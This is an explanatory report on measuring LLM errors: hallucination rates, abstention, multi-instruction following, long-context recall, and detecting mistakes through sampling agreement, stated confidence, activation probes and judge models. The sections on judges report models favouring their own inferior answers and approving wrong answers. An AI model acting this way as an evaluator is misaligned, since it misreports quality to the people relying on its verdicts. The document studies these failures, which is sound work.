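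A model's hallucination rate can rise even when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, although it makes no more false statements than before. Models compared by this rate are also judged on different questions, since each model's rate includes only the questions it failed to answer correctly.

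### Current rates

Artificial Analysis released a new version, v1.1, in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, corrected others, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

These are hallucination rates that the company published between late October and early December 2026, apparently all on v1.1.

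| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | max | about 57% (calculated) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% |

The two figures for Gemini 4 Carbon differ because they come from different effort settings. The lower figure, which some reports give as 4.2%, is for medium effort and comes from Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The 11% figure is for high effort and comes from the company's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, which is also the source for the Opus 5.5 figure. A change in the test probably doesn't explain the difference, since both pages give 4% for Argon. The third-lowest rate on the results page is 8%, so Carbon's rate at high effort must be at least 8% there too.

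With more reasoning, Carbon may find plausible answers to questions it would otherwise decline, but the published figures do not establish this. Claude Fable 5.2's results change little from high to max effort. Its accuracy rises from 77% to 79%, and its calculated hallucination rate stays between 57% and 59%.

Fable 5.2 also shows why the rate should not stand alone. Its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 (the new name for the index) are the highest of any model, and together they imply that about 12% of its responses are wrong. For Carbon at medium effort, that share cannot be much above 4%, but its net score implies that it gets at most about 65% of the questions right. Fable is the better choice if a mistake costs no more than a right answer is worth. At a penalty of 9, its score would fall to about −29, so it would be a poor source of unchecked facts where an error does serious harm.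 (Fable's results include a fallback, so another model may have produced some of the answers.)

A model that knows little can also have a very low rate if it usually declines to answer. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on v1.1. Another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis.

The rates of some large models have fallen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on the original test, down from 92% for its predecessor. Its November article, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the test had changed by then, so the higher figure doesn't show that the newer model is worse. Google's rate fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in about a year, far too large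 a drop for the new questions to explain. A developer can evidently make a leading model decline to answer much more often, although we can't tell from Google's results which change in training achieved this.

Artificial Analysis now also counts hallucination in its overall ranking of models, the kind of change that Kalai and colleagues called for. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the ranking score. The hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, makes up 5%. As a result, a model can lose points by learning more answers. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, which would lower its score by about 0.14 points. Measuring wrong answers as a share of all questions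 would avoid this problem.

All these rates come from questions that only experts would be expected to answer, so they overstate how often the models make false statements in ordinary use.

### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has one correct answer. People also ask questions that have none, and "I don't know" is not always the best reply to them. Three variations on the egg question show the difference:

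- "How many of Nadia's eggs will crack on the way home?" Nobody can know this, so the model should decline.
- "Nadia buys some boxes of six eggs. How many eggs does she have?" The model should ask how many boxes she bought.
- "Why do three boxes of six give Nadia exactly 20 eggs?" The premise is false, and the model should point out that three boxes hold 18.

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues released in 2025, combines 20 sets of questions with problems such as unknown answers, missing information, false premises and outdated facts. They tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at declining to answer. Training models to reason before answering reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem. The result for reasoning models fits the argument about grading,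 because developers often train them on problems that always have a right answer, so declining earns no reward. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

A model can notice a false premise and still fail to act on it. In the 2026 test of impossible premises by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 sometimes pointed out the problem and then helped anyway. A model with a lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience could still do this, because that test rewards declining to answer and never requires a model to correct the question.

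Missing information can be hard to recognize even in a short prompt. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One real meaning is the Production Guild of Great Britain, but asking where the user had seen the letters could also have been a good reply. Grading by accuracy gives no credit for such a question.

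A test with only unanswerable questions would have the opposite flaw, because a model could get a perfect score by declining everything. Testers can prevent this by pairing each question with an answerable version, as Li and colleagues did with hidden requirements. The model would pass the pair only if it asked for the number of boxes when the prompt left that number out, and gave the number of eggs when the prompt included the number of boxes.

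## Why do models miss instructions or details that are in the prompt?

Every added instruction gives a model another chance to make a mistake, so the share of fully correct replies falls much faster than the share of instructions followed. In long prompts, models mostly fail when other passages distract them from the relevant one, or when they have to infer that a passage is relevant. Researchers disagree about whether length alone reduces accuracy.

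### How code grades an instruction

Suppose the prompt for the egg question also tells the model to answer in at most ten words and not to use the letter "e". A program can check both instructions. "Nadia must buy four" passes, while "Nadia needs four boxes" fails because it contains an "e". "Nadia must buy six" also passes, even though the number is wrong, because the program checks only the form of the reply.

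IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, made this kind of grading common. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum length or a required ending. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of instructions the model follows, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts where it follows all of them. If a model follows both egg instructions on one run and only the word limit on another, its instruction-level accuracy is 75% and its prompt-level accuracy is 50%.

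Strict grading checks the reply as written. Loose grading, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes it, also checks edited copies, for example with the first line or the bold type removed, and accepts the reply if any version passes. A reply can therefore pass despite an opening such as "Sure, here is your answer". Strict grading is the better guide when other software will read the reply, because that opening could make the software fail.

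Leading models now score close to the maximum on IFEval, partly because its instructions have become familiar. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types of instruction, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested consistency by expanding each IFEval prompt into a family of ten. Three of the nine new versions reword the original, three add a harmless extra request, and three change a value or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions in only 78.4% of families. If its failures had been independent at that rate, it would have passed all ten in about 66% of families, so its errors clustered in particular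 families, as Astra's did on Humanity's First Exam.

Most models handled rewording better than the other two kinds of change. In a pilot with the small model Qwen3-8B, raising a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail. Faulty prompt versions probably explain little of this, because the screening software caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts with deliberate flaws, although accidental flaws may be harder to spot.

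### Why success falls as instructions are added

Small error rates compound over several instructions, as they did over the five colors in the neon-sign prompt.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models one to 12 instructions at a time. In one example, the model must write an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind", and no letter "e". Avoiding "e" rules out "energy", "renewable" and "the".

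*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread harder instructions from IFBench over a conversation. The conversation's length made no detectable difference, so the drop in the results comes from the number of instructions. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested up to 20 instructions and measured the share that models followed.

| Test | Measure | One instruction | More instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
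| Vasileva, average of 15 models | Followed all | 71% | 5.7% with eight |
| Xu and colleagues, average of 14 models | Followed all | 33% | 12.5% with three |
| *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Claude Sonnet | Share followed | about 96% | 60% with twenty |
| *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, GPT-5-mini | Share followed | about 96% | 20% with twenty |

When given eight instructions, the models Vasileva tested still followed about 41% of the individual instructions. The chance of following every instruction fell below 50% at seven instructions for GPT-5.5, the best model, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, at four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at three or fewer for the other 12 models. Some of these scores may be too low. The program graded the text between two answer tags, or the whole reply if the tags were missing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its replies. Without the tags, any reasoning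 text in the reply would have counted towards the word limit.

Instructions can also conflict with each other. Vasileva found that failures on different instructions were almost unrelated, but only after discarding combinations that no reply could satisfy, which made up about 98% of the combinations of 12 instructions. Ordinary prompts don't go through this filtering. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, and by following the one to reply in JSON, a data format for software, it broke four of the others. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) describes a milder conflict, in which a prompt restricts a reply's total word count, how many sentences it has and how long each sentence can be, so that few replies satisfy all three limits.

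More reasoning helps. In the test by Xu and colleagues, it raised Qwen3.5 27B's share of perfect replies from 22% to 38%. Retrying also helps, because a program can check the replies and pick one that passes, but Vasileva found that five attempts let a model handle only one or two more instructions.

An AI judge can overlook many missed instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study of prompts with ten instructions, in which a judge model passed 66% of replies, but a check by a program showed that only 21% followed every instruction.

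### Why "do not" sometimes fails

Models are more likely to use a forbidden word when it is the obvious answer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to complete 2,500 prompts such as "Spill the ___" with one word, but forbade the expected word ("beans"). When the model's probability of using that word without the ban was below 20%, it broke the ban in 5% of runs. When the probability was at least 80%, it broke the ban in 44% of runs.

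Banning a word in the prompt lowers its probability, but often not by enough. Among the prompts in the top range, the ban cut the average probability from 0.93 to 0.22 when the model obeyed, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 when it did not. The model computes each token in 28 successive layers, and the two groups diverged in the last six.

When a prompt bans a word, naming the word can make the model more likely to use it. This popular explanation accounts for a minority of failures at most, because the effect occurred in 27% of the prompts where the model broke the ban and 13% of those where it obeyed.

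Word bans are much easier to follow when the model can use other words instead. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, added a second task, such as a math problem, to IFEval prompts and tested three models. Compliance with word bans barely changed, while compliance with some instructions about the end of the reply fell by up to 50 percentage points. Each instruction type had only six prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. A model writing an essay can replace a banned word with a synonym, but Rana's model had to answer with a single word and could not use the natural one.

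Mittal also put the instruction under a prominent heading and repeated a reminder at the end, which raised overall compliance to 90–100%. That increase probably overstates the benefit of these changes, because the new prompts also left out the original writing task, which gave the model less to do.

### How attention works in a long prompt

To produce each token, a model weighs the earlier tokens by a process called attention. It gives each one a score s, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

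share of the relevant text = e^s / (e^s + sum of e^score for all other text)

If the relevant statement has a score of 10 and each of 1,000 filler tokens has a score of 0, the statement gets about 96% of the attention. Adding two near-copies with the same score would reduce its share to about 33%, a much larger drop than the 1,000 filler tokens cause. Real models repeat this calculation many times in parallel, with different scores.

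Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how prompt length and competing statements affect recall in five small open models. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. With neutral filler, one model stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When statements about other secret codes took the place of the filler, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The amount of attention on the correct statement predicted errors far better than prompt length did.

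Statements that gave the river a different code caused most of the harm. Statements about other codes, such as that of a lamp, caused little harm in prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens. If a prompt gives two codes for the river and doesn't indicate which is correct, the question has no single right answer, so the experiment is better evidence about how models handle contradictory prompts than about how well they find information.

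### Finding a fact in long text

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model must answer a question about a fact (the needle) hidden in long, mostly irrelevant text. The test measures whether the model can find and repeat the fact. *Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (2026) notes that modern models can get near-perfect scores on simple versions, which rarely contain similar but wrong passages.

Models find a detail in a long prompt more easily when the question shares words with it. If the question mentions a secret code and only one sentence does too, the model can find that sentence mostly by matching words. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, avoids such matches. In one example, the prompt includes the statement that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. Answering it requires the fact that brandade contains fish. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short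 prompts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and 11 of the 13 models tested lost more than half of their short-prompt accuracy at that length.

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on prompts of up to a million characters, roughly 200,000 tokens. When a question required two facts hidden among unrelated ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were at least 98% accurate at every length tested.

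The researchers also adapted NoLiMa to make models cite the lines that supported their answers. In one version, a second sentence stated the background fact that links the needle to the question.

| | Cited the main clue | Cited the background fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |

The low figure for Sonnet 4.5 in the last column is hard to interpret. A model that learned in training what brandade contains doesn't need the sentence about it, so Sonnet 4.5 may have omitted the citation without missing the sentence. A missing citation for the main clue is more serious, because the model could not have learned about Stuart from its training data.

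The position of a detail in the prompt used to matter a great deal. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study, found that models answered best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end. Banerjee and colleagues placed clues at several depths, but their main results are averages across those depths, so they don't show whether models still do worse with details in the middle. For lists of instructions, position now seems to have little effect. Vasileva shuffled up to 12 instructions and found almost no link between an instruction's position and whether a model followed it. Position may matter more in much longer lists. In IFScale, a 2025 test described by Kutomanov, models missed later instructions more often when the list contained 150 to 200 instructions.

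### Does length alone cause errors?

A model can find everything it needs in a long prompt and still get the answer wrong. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the facts and the question. Llama 3.1 8B still reproduced 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24%. In another example, with 25,000 blank spaces instead of essays, a model wrote that x2 was 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2.

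Spaces affected some models far more than others. Adding 30,000 spaces lowered Claude 3.5's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 68 percentage points, but GPT-4o's by only one. The researchers then masked the filler so the model could not attend to it, but kept the rest of the prompt in the same positions. Accuracy still fell, and they concluded that length itself lowers accuracy.

Liu disputes this, arguing that such gaps never occur in training. In the secret-code test, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Long runs of spaces, which are also unusual, lowered a small model's score on the multiple-choice questions from 59% to 36% at about 4,000 tokens, while ordinary neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Liu's argument is convincing for finding facts but weaker for reasoning, because Liu did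 not test longer visible filler on the multiple-choice questions, and earlier work found that even one irrelevant sentence could spoil a model's reasoning in a short prompt.

### Telling three causes apart

Suppose a shop's long list of rules includes "always add one spare box". Nadia needs four boxes to get 20 eggs, so the right answer is five, but the model answers "four". The model may have missed the rule, found it but not used it, or followed another rule in the list, "never order more than the customer needs". A tester can separate these causes by changing the prompt.

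| Change | Did not find the rule | Found it but did not use it | Followed the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the other rule with neutral text of the same length | Still "four" | Still "four" | "Five" |
| Ask separately for every rule about the number of boxes | Spare-box rule missing | Spare-box rule listed | Both rules listed |
| Keep only the spare-box rule and the question | "Five" | "Five" if the surrounding text was to blame | "Five" |

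The second test should use separate runs, because asking for evidence can change the answer. In the adapted NoLiMa test, asking for citations raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points on prompts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. Asking for citations is therefore a useful remedy, but a poor way to diagnose the original error.

Each test also needs repeated runs. If the model lists the spare-box rule in 19 of 20 runs but answers "five" in only 12, missing the rule probably explains about one of the eight errors.

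The competing information may come from training instead of the prompt. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced the background fact with one that contradicts common knowledge, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 28% to 8%, while the accuracy of GLM-5.2, another open model, fell only from 79% to 72%. A tester can detect this kind of error by restoring the ordinary fact and checking whether the model then answers correctly, but deleting a competing sentence from the prompt can't fix it.

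A test with conflicting instructions is fair only if the prompt makes clear which one takes priority. Even then, older models often chose the wrong one. According to *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a 2025 study found that GPT-4o obeyed the primary instruction 47% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20%. If the shop's list doesn't rank its two rules, "four" is a defensible answer, and the tester should correct the prompt before counting that answer as an error.

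## How can an error be caught without an answer key?

Without an answer key, a tester can look for indirect signs that an answer is wrong. The model's answers may vary between runs, its stated confidence may be low, its internal activity may resemble the activity that produced earlier mistakes, or another model may reject the answer. Checking for these signs catches many intermittent errors but often misses systematic ones.

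Each method scores every answer, and a higher score should mean the answer is more likely to be right. Researchers usually judge a method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

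Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

### Agreement between runs

Asking the same question several times is the simplest check, but two answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement in meaning instead. Their method has three steps:

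1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. The researchers used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of answers in group c:

entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Suppose ten runs of the egg question give seven answers that mean four boxes, two that mean three and one that means five. "Four boxes" and "Nadia must buy 4" go in the same group. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of 2.30, and ten with the same meaning would give 0. The tester picks a cutoff and has a person check any prompt whose entropy is above it.

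The grouping can go wrong. One model, asked when a television service launched, answered "1998" on some runs and "1 October 1998" on others. The software put these in separate groups, so the model looked unsure even though its answers were compatible.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning. The models date from 2023 and are small by today's standards. The main drawback is that the tester has to generate ten extra answers to every question and compare them.

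### Why a repeated error looks certain

If the model wrongly replies "three" in all ten runs, the answers form one group with a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar acknowledged this in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors in four open models. They sampled 15 answers per question and counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on those that repeated. The second result follows almost by definition, because an error that never varies gets the lowest possible entropy. More worryingly, larger models made far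 fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so semantic entropy misses a larger share of their errors.

Reasoning can also make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning on. The chance of a match rose in all ten comparisons across models and question sets. But reasoning also prevented many errors, and the share of problems that the models got right in fewer than half their runs fell from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement still had an AUROC of at least 0.80 with reasoning on, so it remains useful for catching errors.

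On hard questions, an answer can be wrong even when most runs agree on it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 50 runs per question from GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering. When at least 80% of runs agreed on an answer to a graduate-level science question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time, though Ding notes that a few of the answer keys may be wrong. The error rate should be far lower on elementary tasks.

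Some of that agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29% on 48 questions. That sample is small, but shuffling the options between runs is an easy precaution. If a model tends to pick the same letter regardless of the answer beside it, its answers will then vary between runs.

### Stated confidence

Asking the model how sure it is costs only a few extra tokens. A model is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, 60% of the time when it states 60%, and so on. The Brier score compares the stated probability p with the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

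Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets nine right and states 90% confidence each time. Each right answer contributes 0.01 and the wrong one contributes 0.81, so the average is 0.09. The model would have scored 0.18 if it had stated 60% each time, and 0.10 if it had stated 100%. A model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

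Good calibration alone doesn't help find the mistake. The model that states 90% ten times is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the wrong answer has the same score as the right ones. If it had stated 95% for the nine right answers and 45% for the wrong one, its Brier score would have fallen to about 0.02, and its AUROC would have been 1.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions in July 2026. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100.

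The benchmark's baseline, a model that guesses among the four options and states 25% confidence each time, scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The last column of the table gives a stricter comparison, calculated from the published accuracy. A model with accuracy a that always states a as its confidence scores a(1 − a).

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always stated its average accuracy |
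|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for the best score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro owes more of its score to accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6's confidence is more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 does worse than the official baseline, but its confidence still helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done as well by stating 69% confidence every time. The human row comes from one volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so it is only a rough reference point.

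A quarter of the questions are unknowable, and a model can score well on those by recognizing that they are unknowable and stating 25% confidence. This is a different skill from noticing an arithmetic error. The models tested are all older than today's leading models, whose stated confidence may be more or less accurate.

More reasoning does not reliably improve calibration. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened to 0.121 at high effort. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) found that extra reasoning made GPT-5.2's calibration worse on 300 questions from a prediction market. Those questions were about events after the models' training, so reasoning could not supply the missing facts.

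Models also tend to state the same few high confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that this raises the Brier score whenever the true chance of being right is far from those values. If a model has a 70% chance of being right but only states 90% or 95%, its expected score is at least 0.04 worse than if it stated 70%. Stated confidence can also be illogical. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* reports that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. This is like being less sure that Nadia needs at least three boxes than that she needs exactly four.

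A model's stated confidence may be of little help when the question is faulty. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026) reports that, in five open models, confidence tracked whether an answer was right but hardly varied with whether the question could be answered. When told to check the premises first, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74% of false premises, but also to 57% of sound ones.

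### Classifiers trained on internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to estimate whether the model's answer is right. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation in the list h by a weight from a list w, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

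P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and labels each answer as right or wrong. Software then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. Only the training questions need an answer key. A trained probe takes very little compute to run, but it requires access to the model's activations, which users of Claude, GPT or Gemini don't have.

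A model's activations can help predict whether its answer will be correct before it writes anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of each programming request. The probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on prompt length alone. Long reasoning makes such early predictions harder. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe scored only 0.64 on GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, although a more flexible probe scored 0.76. The outcome may depend partly on choices the model makes while it reasons, which a probe cannot detect before the reasoning starts.

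Probes catch some errors that repeated sampling misses. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

The main weakness of probes is transfer to new subjects, and the evidence on this is mixed. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained a linear probe on trivia, and it outperformed the comparison methods on other question sets, except on the school word problems in GSM8K. Tan and colleagues trained probes on trivia and tested them on science questions, and vice versa. On repeated errors, the probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on the kind of question they were trained on and 0.69 to 0.79 on the other kind. Trivia and science questions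 both test factual recall, so a probe trained on them may do worse on counting or following instructions. A company would need labeled examples from its own work to find out.

Probes can also estimate semantic entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained them to do this from a single pass through the model. Such a probe is trained to predict disagreement among a model's answers, so it would probably miss errors that the model repeats in every answer too.

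### A second model as judge

A tester can give the question and the answer to a second model, the judge, and ask whether the answer is right. This takes one extra call, and more computation if the judge reasons at length. Li and colleagues found that a judge can be very accurate when its prompt includes the correct answer. Without an answer key, the judge has to solve the problem itself, and if it also arrives at three boxes, it will approve the wrong answer.

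Judges are more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models, accepting wrong answers accounted for 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites similar results for judges without a reference answer. Accepting a wrong answer is the more harmful mistake when the goal is to catch errors, because nobody looks at an accepted answer again.

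One remedy is to have the judge answer the question first, then compare its answer with the one being judged. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helped when the judge's own answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. The method therefore suits a judge that is already accurate on the subject.

### Do judges favor their own answers?

Models that judge answers often prefer their own, but a model that writes good answers should rank them highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, controls for quality by comparing how outside judges and the model that wrote an answer rank that same answer. If the outside judges rank it third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the answer's quality can't explain the two-place difference. A mistaken belief still could, because a model that has a fact wrong will favor any answer containing the same mistake.

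Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these causes. They took questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how often it preferred that answer to a better one. Then they repeated the measurement with an equally poor answer from another model in place of the judge's. For example, if a judge prefers its own worse answer in 40% of cases and the other model's in 36%, only 4 percentage points are due to authorship and the other 36 to poor judgement.

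Poor judgement of this kind explained about 90% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance once it was corrected for. The remaining self-preference was sometimes large. Gemma 2 9B preferred its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time on one set of requests, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction. These experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the proportions may differ for current models. Poor judgement and self-preference have the same effect for a tester, because both let wrong answers through.

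### Mistakes that judge and judged share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they approve wrong answers that they would have given too. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent judges that such a panel is worth is

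k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

A judge from a different company seems the obvious solution, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found little benefit. They had pairs of open models assess the same claims and calculated how often both accepted a false one. If the two models accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, that rate is

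p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 in one set of tests. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, this reduces the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with a judge that accepts only 5% of false claims would reduce that share to 2.9%. Accuracy is therefore a better basis for choosing a judge than model family.

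Studies differ on how often models share a specific mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of a Qwen model. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions that both got wrong. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ding counted only questions that both models failed, and each question had only three wrong options. Open-ended questions allow more distinct wrong answers, so a second model should be more useful for catching errors there.

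Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. The tester gives each model two opposite claims, such as "Nadia needs more than three boxes" and "Nadia needs three boxes or fewer". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But the check misses the error if a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. The check caught 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written verdicts, depending on the question set.

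### Comparing and combining the methods

Tan and colleagues tested several methods on the same answers, so the comparison is fair. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets. In the second row, the model is asked whether its own answer is true, and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "True".

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
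| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, new subject | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, same subject | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on two models, new subject | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Probes did best on both kinds of error, and every method did worse on errors that repeat. The comparison used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and did not include a stated percentage or a separate judge model.

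AUROC figures from different studies are harder to compare, partly because the highest possible score depends on the test. On multiple-choice questions, no method can tell a lucky guess from knowledge. Althoubi calculates that more than half of Gemma 3 12B's right answers on one four-option test were lucky, which limits any method to an AUROC of about 0.74. Agreement's score of 0.61 on that test is therefore less poor than it looks.

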